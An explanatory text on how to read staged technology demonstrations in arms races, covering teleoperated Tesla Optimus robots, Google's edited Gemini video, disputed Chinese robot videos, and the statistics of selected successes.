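# Staged technology demonstrations and arms races: how to read a rival's display, judge the response and check the claim

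## What a staged demonstration is and what a rival must work out from it

Governments and companies have long shown off new machines at parades, trade fairs and launch events, and lately in online videos. Whoever stages the display picks the task and the setting, and usually decides how many attempts the public sees. Rivals often have little other evidence, so they estimate the other side's technology partly from the display. If the estimate alarms them, they may spend more, restrict trade or take bigger risks in their own programmes. Two sides are in an arms race when each keeps building because the other does.

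In March 2026, for example, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, an American company that sells data for training AI systems, told a US House subcommittee about the humanoid robots that had performed martial arts on Chinese television the month before. He said the same robots could barely get through a dance a year earlier, and he called this progress "the speed of this competition," according to The Star's *US sounds alarm over China’s humanoid robots amid security concerns*.

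Fenkell drew a conclusion about two countries from two television performances. He may have been right, but two performances are weak evidence for such a broad claim. The experts in a Taipei Times (2026) report on the same broadcast disagreed about what it showed, and some pointed to the robots' limitations and the state's interest in the spectacle.

### Four kinds of demonstration

A curated demonstration is a public display of a capability in which the party showing it chose the task, the setting, the footage or the number of attempts. Calling a demonstration curated does not imply that it is dishonest. Almost every product launch is curated, and so is an honest laboratory's film of its robot's best run. There are four kinds of demonstration, which differ in how the machine's real performance relates to what the viewer sees.

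A demonstration can be genuine but selected, meaning that the machine did what it appeared to do, under conditions that suited it. The dances of Unitree, the Chinese company whose robots Fenkell described, seem to be an example. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that nobody was steering the robots remotely, but that the dances reveal little about their capacity for useful work. Geopolitechs' *Kung Fu Robot at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala* cites an industry observer who calls the television stage a "comfort zone", unlike factories, homes and farmland, where the ground and the light vary and people behave unpredictably. Such a demonstration misleads viewers through a selection effect, in which they see only successes, or only the best attempts, and take them for the usual ones.

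Hidden people can also assist the machine. The most common method is teleoperation, in which a person at a distance controls a robot in whole or in part. The robotics site Hizook describes a film of the PR1, an early Stanford robot, in which a human operator controlled the robot throughout and viewers had no way to know it. The hardware could make those movements, but the robot lacked autonomy, the ability to perceive, decide and act on a task without a person controlling it at that moment. Such help can continue after the demonstration and become part of the product. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, the roboticist recalls a supermarket chain where customers took what they wanted and left without going through a checkout. Remote workers spent an hour or more on each customer, watching video to see what had gone into the basket.

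In an edited or simulated demonstration, some of the apparent performance comes from the footage, not the machine. The NESS (2024), a blog on science and scepticism, lists speeding up the video and cutting out failures among the usual methods. A company may also show a computer simulation in place of the machine. Some firms now label their clips as autonomous or teleoperated and show the playback speed on screen, which takes little effort and makes an otherwise misleading video informative.

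A false demonstration shows something the machine cannot do at all, or a machine that does not exist. For example, when Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid robot in 2021, the "robot" was a person in a costume, according to Quartz, though the costume probably fooled no one.

The kinds overlap. Somebody apparently sped up the PR1 film as well as hiding the operator, so it counts as both assisted and edited.

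### Why a real feat misleads

A viewer who has ruled out every trick can still badly overestimate what a system can do. According to Brooks's first law, people who watch an AI system perform one task immediately estimate its competence at related tasks, and the estimate is usually far too high. The same inference is sound for human performers because human abilities go together. Someone who can land a backflip can almost certainly also climb a ladder and pick up a drink. But engineers can train a robot to do acrobatics while it still struggles to grasp a can of Coke, an example Understanding AI takes from a specialist.

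Viewers are more likely to overestimate a robot that looks human. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that people who see a humanoid robot dance assume it can do everything a dancing person could do, but would find the same movement by a bare robot arm merely "cool". On the radio programme Science Friday, the journalist James Vincent described the problem with a phrase from Nvidia's director of robotics, the blind gymnast, which performs perfectly but cannot adapt to anything around it. Scientific American applied the same reasoning to a robot that ran a half marathon. We can infer much less about balance, perception and resilience from its finish than from a human runner's. Brooks told the magazine that it would have been amazing if the robot had run safely in a crowd.

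When a real feat, such as a robot's backflip, leads the public to overestimate a technology, the mistake is harder to correct than one caused by a fake, because a reporter has no hidden operator to expose.

A rival can also dismiss a display too readily. Western competitors often deride Chinese robot shows as preprogrammed, and Semafor grants that they have a point. Yet Beijing's World Humanoid Robot Games, where robots run into walls on camera, also serve as a public benchmark. Between the first games and the second, the best standing high jump by a humanoid rose from 0.95 to 2.88 metres, according to Fortune (2026). A rival who dismissed the event as propaganda would have missed a threefold gain in a year. The same article cites experts who say that humanoids are still used mostly for demonstrations, performances and research, which is compatible with that gain. Brooks goes too far in discounting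 when he states flatly in his essay that large language models cannot reason, a judgement that now looks wrong.

### The chain of questions

To get from a display to a sensible response, a rival has to answer seven questions.

1. What did the machine do, and who controlled it?
2. Can it do so reliably, outside the conditions its makers chose?
3. How many such machines exist?
4. Whom was the display for?
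5. What will the viewer's own government do about it?
6. Does that response make the competition more dangerous?
7. How could someone check the original claim?

The answers to the first three questions make up a capability estimate, which is a judgement, with stated uncertainty, of what a rival's technology can do, how reliably and in what numbers. By comparing that estimate with its own forces, a side arrives at the perceived gap, the difference in capability it believes exists between itself and the rival, whether or not that difference is real. An example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians feared a Soviet lead that did not exist.

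Small errors multiply when a rival estimates a capability in several steps. Suppose a country films a robot unloading crates. The robot actually moves 20 crates an hour when it works, it works 40% of the time, and the country has 100 of them, so the fleet moves 20 × 0.4 × 100 = 800 crates an hour. A foreign analyst watches the film and guesses 30 crates an hour, 60% of the time and 150 robots. Each guess is 1.5 times too high, a plausible error, but together they give 2,700 crates an hour, about 3.4 times the true figure. A sceptical colleague whose guesses are each too low by the same factor gets about 240, so their estimates differ more than elevenfold.

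If a rival's errors in estimating the machines' speed, reliability and number were independent and as likely to be high as low, all three estimates would be too high only one time in eight. Usually some of the errors would cancel. A curated demonstration pushes all three estimates up, because its makers chose the fast run, cut the breakdowns and filled the frame with machines.

This is also why the estimate should include its uncertainty. In *Military Threats*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev describes a state that faces an ultimatum and prefers to wait if the chance of an attack is below 50%, but to strike first if it is above 50%. New information can then change what the state does without changing its preferences. Revising the estimate from 5% to 40% would not affect its decision, but revising it from 45% to 55% would lead it to strike first. An analyst who reports only "they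 have it" or "it was a trick" leaves out the probability the state needs to make that decision.

### Capability, intention and the cost of a signal

A military threat depends on both capability, which is what a state could do, and intention, which is what it means to do. In Slantchev's account, a threat succeeds only if the opponent believes that the state is likely enough to fight and that fighting would be worse than giving way. A robot that carries loads over rubble might serve a rescue team or an infantry platoon, and a film of it would not show which. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) similarly argues that converting a civilian general-purpose AI model to military use costs little, so other states struggle to tell why a government is building one. Intentions can also change quickly as officials come and go or change their minds, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026)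 calls the type shift problem.

Signalling theory helps a rival decide what to believe. A rival learns little from a signal that a weak party can send as easily as a strong one. Any firm can hire a video editor, for example, so a slick film is poor evidence that the robot in it is good. A costly signal is better evidence because it is an act that a weaker or less capable party would find too expensive or too risky to imitate. The textbook case, which Patell and Guest take from the political scientist James Fearon, is mobilising troops in a crisis, since a government unwilling to pursue the dispute would be reluctant to pay for it.

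*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways of making a signal costly. A leader can sink costs, bearing them now whatever happens later, or tie hands, making a public commitment that will be painful to break. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds costs that fall due in instalments, such as continuing inspections, and up-front costs that the sender can recover over time if it behaves as promised.

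Most of that work concerns intentions. A signal of capability has to meet a stricter standard, which is that sending it must do more harm to a country that lacks the capability than to one that has it. An expensive televised show does not meet that standard, because a country with poor robots could spend the same amount. Letting a rival's engineer choose the task on the morning of the test does, because it carries little risk if the robot works and is humiliating if it does not.

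### What makes a race risky

Any arms race can waste money and sour relations. In a risky race, developing the technology is itself dangerous, because going faster means taking less care and an accident would harm both sides. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this formally. Each state divides its effort between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance that the winner's technology causes a disaster for everyone. A contest to build better dancing robots hardly qualifies as a risky race, since a robot that falls over doesn't injure anyone in the rival country. A race for a new pathogen would qualify, and a race for AI systems that their makers cannot reliably control might too. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races, includes accidental escalation of a crisis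 and uncontrolled proliferation among the shared risks.

A state's beliefs about its rival affect how careful it thinks it can be. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations. The government pressed on, partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein said afterwards that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

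*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines how people behave under this kind of pressure, using the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development and advanced one step, or Unsafe development and advanced one and a half, with better immediate pay and a growing chance of a setback. The researchers capped that chance at 10%, 60% or 90% in different groups. They had predicted that a higher cap would make players more careful, but they found no difference between 60% and 90%. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Falling behind also made Unsafe choices more likely, though that result was less certain, reaching statistical significance in only one of the two fullest analyses.

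The researchers looked for these patterns after their main hypotheses had failed, so the patterns need further testing. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in a risky race is shared. The players were reacting to what their opponents had actually done, so the experiment did not test whether an exaggerated report of a rival's progress would have the same effect.

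### Two rivalries

Most of the evidence on how governments read each other's displays comes from two rivalries. The first is the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union (late 1940s to 1991). The Soviets kept foreigners out of important factories and airfields, so what they chose to show at parades and air shows strongly influenced Western estimates. Both sides had nuclear weapons and reason to fear error in either direction. A country that overestimated its rival could build missiles that the rival would then feel obliged to match, and a country that underestimated its rival could be left exposed.

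The United States and China compete in AI, chips and robots while trading with each other, and companies stage many of the displays. Fenkell (2026), in *Statement by Max Fenkell*, gives the United States the advantage in AI models and computing power and China the advantage in data and deployment, though his employer sells data and stands to gain if Congress agrees. China made 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, about 90% of the world's output, according to *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. That is still tiny beside an annual output of 556,000 industrial robots, and most of the major Chinese makers rely in some way on products from the American chip company Nvidia.

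MERICS puts the price of Unitree's G1 humanoid at around €11,650, so a foreign laboratory can buy one and take it apart, which no American laboratory could do with a Soviet bomber. Buying foreign-made humanoids may become harder in the United States. AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission moved in July 2026 to ban imports of new ones.

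## Establish what the machine did and who controlled it

One robot can be under several kinds of control at once, so an analyst has to ask about each function separately. The NESS post *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* reports the views of the roboticist Christian Hubicki, who lists preprogrammed control alongside autonomy and teleoperation. A preprogrammed robot carries out fixed instructions, as dancing robots often do. A humanoid could keep its own balance while someone in another room moves its arms and talks through its loudspeaker. The analyst should then record that the balancing was autonomous but the arm movements and speech were not.

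### Six checks, in order

The checks below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest. Anyone with a web browser can trace a clip to its source, but attending a live test usually depends on the maker's cooperation.

The analyst should find the original footage and its date before studying what the machine does. In February 2026 social media users in several languages shared a 48-second clip of a dozen humanoid robots firing machine guns on a snowy training ground, supposedly in China. Steinwehr (2026), in *Fact check*, identified the clip as AI-generated. The original post also carries the maker's caption and disclaimers, which people often leave out when they repost a clip.

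Judging the pace of progress requires accurate dates. One admirer of Tesla's robots wrote on X that the company had gone from a person in a robot suit in 2022 to an actual robot in 2024. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Beer-Pouring Optimus Robots Are Not Autonomous* points out that the costume appeared in 2021, so the same progress took three years, not two. Tracing a clip establishes who made the claim and when, but a genuine company video can still mislead.

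The next things to check for are cuts, changed speed and compositing (combining separate images into one picture, such as a real robot in front of computer-generated ones). Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, examined a Tesla video of its humanoid robot, Optimus. He found that only one shot, a slow walk on flat ground, lasted more than a few seconds, while in every other sequence the point of view changed after two or three seconds. Righetti says in NYU's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot* that the lack of one continuous shot of the full job is usually a sign of poor performance. Scientific papers in his field require uncut footage.

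A change in the film's speed is easier to measure. A dropped object falls a distance h = ½gt², where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared, so a cup that falls 1.2 metres takes about half a second to land. If it lands in a quarter of a second on screen, the film is running at double speed. None of these signs proves that the machine failed. Nearly all advertising films contain cuts, and a robot in a speeded-up film still did the task, but more slowly than it appears to.

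Operators, tethers and minders are sometimes visible at the edge of the frame. In January 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt, and viewers noticed a hand that repeatedly entered the frame. According to Gizmodo, a person just off screen was making the folding movements and the robot was copying them. Competitors then began adding the words "no teleoperation" to their own videos. A visible cable may carry only power, however, and a person nearby may be there only to press a stop button. Hubicki warns that a heavy robot can injure someone just by falling, so a careful company would post a minder beside an autonomous robot too. A video that shows no operator is weak evidence of autonomy, because the operator can be in another building.

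The analyst can also compare the machine's response time with the time the best known system would need to record a question, interpret it, compose a reply and start moving. If the machine answers faster than that, either a person is answering or an editor has removed the pause. This test goes out of date quickly, and a fast reply is already weaker evidence of a hidden person than it used to be. Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* presents an assistant that talks about what its camera sees, in demonstrations that the company says it filmed in one continuous take and in real time.

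Scripting is harder to see. An outsider can ask who chose the task, what information the makers gave the machine in advance and, for an AI model, exactly which words and images they entered. The most informative test is a surprise, such as moving an object just before the robot reaches for it. A preprogrammed robot will reach for the old position. A robot that adjusts could be autonomous or controlled remotely by a person. Cutting the radio link can distinguish the two, although an autonomous robot whose AI model runs on a distant server would also stop.

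Finally, the analyst should seek an uncut take or a live witness. An uncut take shows that the machine completed the whole task at least once, but not how many attempts failed first or whether anybody was steering. A witness can walk round the machine and ask questions, but the host still decides what the witness sees. At Google's 2024 developer conference, a Digital Trends reporter spent about ten minutes with Project Astra and was impressed. Google did not allow photos or videos, and the system ran on a laptop connected to a camera, whereas it had run on a phone in the keynote.

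### Tesla's "We, Robot" event, October 2024

On 10 October 2024 Tesla unveiled a driverless taxi at the Warner Bros. studio lot in Burbank, California. Optimus robots mixed with the guests, pouring drinks, giving high fives, posing for selfies, chatting and playing rock-paper-scissors. Hetzner reported in *Elon Musk’s Optimus bot stole the show at Tesla’s robo-taxi unveil* (2024) that Musk announced the robots would "walk among you" and gave no indication that people were controlling them.

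Several signs revealed that people were operating the robots. Each robot had a different voice and replied at once, with gestures. Hubicki said that he and other roboticists could tell immediately from the way the upper bodies moved. According to heise online's *We, Robots*, the robots also moved very surely in a dark room. When Robert Scoble, a technology commentator, asked one robot how much of it was AI, the voice said it couldn't disclose that, then conceded that "it might be some". Another guest who asked got a more direct answer, "Today I'm assisted by a human."

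That admission largely settles the question for that robot. The different voices are much weaker evidence, since a designer could give every autonomous robot its own voice. The speed of the replies was a better clue in 2024 than it would be now.

Within days, Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas confirmed that the robots relied on "tele-ops (human intervention)", as quoted in The New York Sun's *Optimus Robots at Tesla’s Cybercab Event Were Controlled by Humans*. He called the event "more a demonstration of degrees of freedom and agility", according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event*. A degree of freedom is one independent way a joint can move, so Jonas was crediting the hardware. He saw no clear sign of significant progress beyond what the market already knew.

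Milan Kovac, one of the chief engineers on Optimus, then wrote on X that the robots "were human assisted to some extent". According to Notebookcheck's *Tesla confirms Optimus bots at Robotaxi event were human-assisted*, he also wrote in the post that about 20 robots were active at all times, that they "walked, balanced and danced on their own" for about four hours, and that only one fell, when somebody's handbag caught its hand. If his figures are right, the robots fell once in roughly 80 robot-hours, but those hours include time spent serving at a bar, which involves little walking.

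Kovac had an obvious interest in saying so, but two other sources support his claim about the walking. People familiar with the event told Bloomberg that the robots walked without external control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024). Hubicki reached the same conclusion from the physics. A walking robot must keep adjusting its balance using continuous feedback about its body's position, and a remote operator does not get that feedback with current technology. Hetzner therefore went too far in writing that the machines exhibited no true artificial intelligence.

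Hubicki's argument covers only balance. A person with a joystick could choose where a robot goes while the robot keeps itself upright. Kovac's phrase "on their own" may rule that out, or he may have meant only that the robots kept their own balance. So the robots balanced themselves and people controlled most of the conversation and drink handling, but it is unclear who chose the route through the crowd.

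One of Bloomberg's sources said Tesla used operators because Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, which left too little time to get the software ready. If that is true, the use of operators in Burbank reveals little about how well Optimus could work alone in Tesla's laboratories.

The guests included people who value technology companies for a living. Gene Munster, an investor, later acknowledged that the robots might have been remotely controlled and that he had been "fooled". Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, wrote that a robot that could mimic humans was "potentially much closer to a reality" than people had thought. Hubicki thought the important question was how Tesla compared with its competitors in autonomous control, and a guest who did not know about the operators would have overestimated the company's progress by years.

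Within a week of the event, Tesla posted a video of Optimus walking round a Tesla facility, with on-screen text stating that the robot can explore unfamiliar spaces and avoid people and obstacles autonomously. This is better evidence than the party because Tesla labelled the playback speed and who was in control. But as *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* points out, Tesla filmed in a controlled environment, nobody outside the company knew how many takes it needed, and Optimus did only some of what it had done in Burbank.

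### The fall in Miami, December 2025

The evidence of remote control was much weaker in Miami. In early December 2025 Tesla held an event there called "Autonomy Visualized", where an Optimus robot handed out bottles of water. A guest's video shows the robot knocking some bottles off the table, raising both hands towards its head and falling backwards. Electrek (2025) described the gesture as removing a nonexistent headset, and took it as a sign that a human operator had taken off a virtual-reality headset before disconnecting from the robot.

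Other outlets soon repeated the conclusion without saying that it was an inference. Jalopnik's *Tesla Robot Teleoperator Crashes Out In Hilarious Fashion* stated that an operator had let the robot crash to the floor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) was more careful, writing in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* that the cause was unknown and that Tesla had not immediately answered questions.

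The inference is reasonable. Tesla had used remote operators at a public event before, it has trained its robots with workers in motion-capture suits and headsets, and reaching for its face has no obvious use for a robot handing out water. But if some of the training recordings ended with a worker taking off a headset, an autonomous robot might have learned the movement as a way to finish a task. Or it may have thrown up its arms as it lost its balance. Both alternatives seem less likely than an operator, but the video doesn't rule out either. An analyst should record the case as "probably teleoperated, unconfirmed", and could settle it with Tesla's control logs or the testimony of someone who was in the room with the operators, if there were any.

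The fall itself does not indicate who controlled the robot. Electrek notes that robots often fall during development, and that Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker, lost no credibility by publishing reels of its failures. The Miami inference also does not extend to other Optimus displays. In October 2025 Musk described a video of the robot practising martial arts as "AI, not tele-operated", and a gesture at a water table two months later neither confirms nor refutes that claim.

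### Google's Gemini video, December 2023

The makers of an AI model can help it without a remote human operator, through the prompt, which is the words and images they give it. The audience may never see this prompt. Google introduced its Gemini model on 6 December 2023 with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". A presenter talks, sketches, shuffles cups and makes hand gestures, and Gemini appears to watch and reply almost at once.

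Google published its own account of the process on the same day, *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), which shows still photographs and typed prompts where the video seems to show live footage and speech. Google later confirmed to the BBC that it had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text" (*Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*). The two versions differ as follows.

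| Moment | What the edited video appears to show | What Google described |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | The presenter silently makes three gestures and Gemini names the game | Gemini received all three gestures in one image, with the question "What do you think I'm doing?" and a hint that it was a game |
| Planets | Gemini corrects the order of the Sun, Saturn and Earth after a short question | The typed question added an instruction to consider the distance from the Sun |
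| Cups and ball | Gemini follows the ball as the cups move | The prompt set out the three positions and gave two worked examples of a swap, then Gemini received stills of a new swap |
| Map game | Gemini invents a game of guessing countries | The prompt contained the rules, with an example of a wrong guess and a right one |
| Rubber duck | Gemini works out the material when the presenter squeezes the duck and mentions the squeak | Gemini received a still image, then a typed explanation that the duck squeaks |

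Chen's account is more informative than the video. Given the fist alone, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognised the game only after someone showed it the three hands together and told it to think of games. Chen writes that in the cup game, a fake move that swapped two empty cups sometimes caused the model to make mistakes. Gemini also did impressive things with this help. From stills of a man playing charades, it named the film *The Matrix* and then the scene in which the hero dodges bullets.

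Whoever chose the stills did part of the task for Gemini. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second contains 300 images, and a person who selects the three that matter has already decided where and when to look. The published exchanges are therefore good evidence that Gemini could reason about several pictures at once and follow a pattern from one or two examples, but no evidence that it could pick out the important moments in live video, understand speech or answer at conversational speed.

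Google did disclose some of this. The law firm Kelley Drye records that the video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". Below the video, behind a button marked "more", Google added that it had reduced the delay before each answer and shortened Gemini's outputs, and it linked to Chen's post. Viewers who read both notices but didn't follow the link would have thought that Google had trimmed a live conversation.

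A few days later, Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). TechCrunch accepted that Gemini had produced the responses but still called the video fake, because the interaction on screen had never happened. TechCrunch has the stronger argument, because the claim that impressed people was about the interaction. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, later said the video illustrated what such experiences "could look like".

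In Google's defence, Chen presented his prompts as some of the approaches behind the video, so they may not match every exchange in it word for word. Vinyals later posted a version of the planets question without the hint about the Sun, although its prompt told Gemini that it was an expert on planets.

The National Advertising Division, an American industry body that monitors advertising, opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately showed Gemini's performance. Google agreed to unlist the standalone video and keep it viewable beside the post that explains it, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024). The division closed the case without ruling on the claims.

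Google showed Project Astra, a live visual assistant, to reporters at its 2024 conference, the year after the Gemini video. A competitor who had concluded from this affair that Google was far from having such an assistant would have made a second mistake.

### Genuine footage that looked fake

In about a month at the end of 2025, viewers accused three Chinese robot makers of faking their displays. On 12 November UBTech, a company in Shenzhen, posted a video of hundreds of its Walker S2 humanoids lined up in a warehouse. The robots turned their heads and waved their arms in unison, then marched into shipping containers. Two days later Brett Adcock, the chief executive of the American robot maker Figure, called most of the picture computer-generated. *'It is fake'* (Ngo, 2025) quotes his argument that the front robot's head reflected its surroundings differently from the heads behind it, which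 showed ceiling lights that he called "a giveaway".

Adcock runs a competitor, and he gains if customers and investors doubt that a Chinese company can build humanoids by the hundred. He also knows more than most people about what such robots look like on camera. His interest is a reason to examine his argument closely. The argument is weak because a warehouse ceiling has many lights, and shiny curved heads in different positions will reflect different ones.

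UBTech replied that the video was "100 percent real footage shot on-site" and released a second film, shot by drone in a single take with the original sound, but Adcock was not persuaded. *Doubts on China's robotics strength* (2025), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, carried the company's statement and an invitation to critics to visit China and see for themselves.

A long shot from a moving camera is hard to fake, because every shadow and reflection has to change correctly as the camera passes each robot. UBTech filmed and released the clip itself, so a visit by a sceptical engineer would have been stronger evidence, but a large group of real robots is still by far the likelier explanation. The drone film does not show who or what was controlling them. Robots can march in step by following a fixed routine, without any understanding of a factory. The film also does not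 show how many robots customers had ordered or received. UBTech itself said in January 2026 that the Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as human workers, according to MERICS's *UBTech*.

When the electric carmaker XPeng unveiled a humanoid robot called Iron in Guangzhou on 5 November 2025, it walked so smoothly that people suspected it was a woman in a suit. Within 24 hours the company brought Iron back before reporters, according to newmobility.news' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (2025). An engineer cut open the covering of one leg to expose wires, motors and a metal skeleton, and the robot then walked off the stage.

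This was a better reply than UBTech's because outsiders watched it live and no human leg could have fitted where the machinery was. The walk afterwards showed that the exposed leg worked. XPeng thereby disproved the claim that a person was inside the robot on the second day, and made it very unlikely that one had been inside on the first. The company did not show whether the walk was a fixed routine or an operator elsewhere was choosing the robot's movements, and cutting the leg open could not have revealed either.

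EngineAI, another Shenzhen company, tried to prevent doubts about its T800 robot by stating in its launch video of 3 December 2025 that the film contained "no speed up, no AIGC [AI-generated content], no CGI [computer-generated imagery]". The video showed the robot breaking doors and throwing spinning kicks. Many viewers still didn't believe it. The Express Tribune's *Chinese firm shares video to counter claims* (2025) attributes their suspicion to the cinematic lighting, stylised editing and unusually fluid motion.

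Anyone can type such a notice, so the viewers were right to give it little weight. *Chinese humanoid robot's martial-arts demo sparks skepticism* (Thao, 2025) reports that the next day EngineAI released behind-the-scenes footage of the same movements in a plain studio and outdoors. The footage was good evidence that the T800 could perform the kicks, but it did not show how often the robot fell over while practising them or whether it could find and hit a moving target. *A Viral Video of EngineAI's SE01 Robot Walking* (McKay) reports that people had wrongly dismissed a video of the company's earlier SE01 robot walking outdoors as computer-generated.

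Many of these doubters assumed that a robot that moves too well must be fake. That rule worked when robots shuffled, but it fails more often as the machines improve, and it leads people to reject real advances. It also focused all three disputes on whether the robots physically existed and moved. A rival government would have learned more by asking who or what was controlling them.

The table pairs the commonest signs with an innocent explanation for each and a check that could tell the difference.

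| Sign | Innocent explanation | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| The shot changes every few seconds | Ordinary promotional editing | Ask for one take of the whole task |
| Objects fall or people walk too fast | The maker shortened a slow task and may have said so | Look for a stated playback speed and time a falling object |
| A person or a hand appears near the robot | A minder with a stop button | See whether the robot's movements copy the person's |
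| Instant spoken replies with gestures | A fast speech model | Ask who is speaking, find out where the model runs, then cut the radio link |
| A gesture that suits an operator, such as removing a headset | Movement learned from human recordings, or a loss of balance | Seek control logs or a witness among the staff |
| An AI model answers a vague question perfectly | The model is good at the task | Obtain the exact prompts and images, then repeat the test with new ones |
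| Reflections differ between robots | Different positions under the same lights | Ask for a moving, uncut shot or visit the site |
| Motion looks too smooth to be real | Better motors and better training | Watch the robot live or in plain, unedited footage |

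## Judge whether the machine can do it reliably

Even if the robot in a company's film really folded the shirt with nobody steering it, the film does not show how often the robot would succeed. A factory or an army that wants to use such robots cares mostly about that rate.

### What one published success is worth

A robot that succeeds with probability p on each attempt will succeed at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a robot manages the task 20% of the time and its makers film 20 attempts, their chance of getting at least one clean take is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 98.8%. With a robot that succeeds 90% of the time, they are practically certain to get one. The makers of either robot can therefore publish a flawless clip, and the two clips will look the same.

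The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the rival is capable, divided by its probability if the rival is not. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence gives the analyst no reason to change her belief. Here the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.988, or about 1.01. To update her belief, the analyst multiplies her odds by the ratio. If she began with even odds that the robot was the good one, she now puts the probability at 50.3%.

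Now suppose the company names the task and the time in advance, and the robot gets a single attempt in front of an audience. The good robot succeeds 90% of the time and the poor one 20%, so a success has a ratio of 4.5 and raises the same analyst's confidence that the robot is good from 50% to 82%. Three announced successes in a row would raise it to about 99%, while a failure on the first attempt would lower it to 11%.

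The table gives the value of one published success for different numbers of hidden attempts.

| Attempts filmed | Chance that the poor robot yields a clean take | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the good robot, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 3 | 49% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 1.01 | 50.3% |

Even a clip picked from many attempts is evidence that the robot isn't hopeless. If a robot succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, its makers have an 18% chance of getting a clean take in 20 attempts. A good robot is about 5.5 times as likely to give them one. A rival who says "they probably tried it 20 times" may well be right, but still has to accept that the robot works now and then, which is important news if no robot had ever done the task before.

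The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. But robots often succeed every time with one shirt and never with another. The makers can then get a perfect film in a few attempts by choosing the right shirt.

### Choosing the task, the answer or the version

A robotics contest illustrates how much this choice can hide. In Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026), teams had to build software that completes 100 household tasks with a simulated robot. One entrant's system, described in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), attempted each task ten times on the contest's public test set. It completed 45.4% of the 1,000 runs, but succeeded at least once on 88 of the 100 tasks. Its developers could therefore have released footage of successful runs at 88 tasks, even though the system failed more than half the time.

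A simpler version of the same system completed only 27.2% of its runs but succeeded at least once on 70 tasks. Someone who watched a highlight reel of each version would have trouble telling which was better, even though one succeeds about 1.7 times as often as the other.

The 12 tasks without a single success show that the failures cluster in particular tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard, a 45.4% success rate would have produced at least one success in ten attempts on almost every task. An analyst who sees only the successful chores can't tell which tasks are missing.

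The makers of an AI model can select in the same way. If a model writes a good answer 20% of the time, someone who generates 20 answers will almost always have a good one to publish. A company can also select among versions of the model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, discusses this problem at Arena, a popular leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes. If a company tests several variants privately and publishes only the best score, that score is partly luck. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specialised variants to improve the ranking of its Llama 4 model, which Meta disputed.

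The effect can be large compared with the score differences that make headlines. If ten variants are equally good and chance moves each one's score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest scorer will land about 15 points above its true level on average. In March 2026, 8 points separated the first and second companies on Arena.

Showing only the successes matters much less if anyone can check the output and one success is enough. A mathematical proof is still a proof if the model found it on the thousandth attempt, and an attacker breaking into a computer needs only one method that works. For such tasks the analyst should ask how much all the attempts cost, and not discount the result just because the makers left out the failures.

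### The Spring Festival Gala robots

The robots on China's televised New Year show improved greatly between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 they twirled handkerchiefs in a wobbly folk dance. A year later, according to The Express Tribune's *Kung fu, backflips and bots* (2026), more than a dozen Unitree humanoids performed a kung fu routine with swords, poles and nunchucks beside child martial artists. They imitated "drunken boxing", in which the fighter sways, collapses backwards and gets up again. In another sequence, two dozen robots vaulted over tables and did backflips off a wall.

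These movements are good evidence about the hardware. To do a backflip, a robot needs motors that deliver a large burst of power and joints that survive the landing. As in walking, it also needs a controller that keeps correcting its balance, because choreography alone can't do that. The ability to get up after a planned fall is also useful wherever robots fall by accident.

The number of robots also matters. If 15 robots perform together and each has an independent 95% chance of finishing without an obvious mistake, all 15 will succeed only 46% of the time. For a 90% chance of a clean group performance, each robot would have to be 99.3% reliable. If the broadcast showed one continuous performance of the kung fu routine, it was much stronger evidence of reliability than a film of a single robot doing the same moves. If the broadcaster edited it together from rehearsals, this argument fails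 and the earlier table applies.

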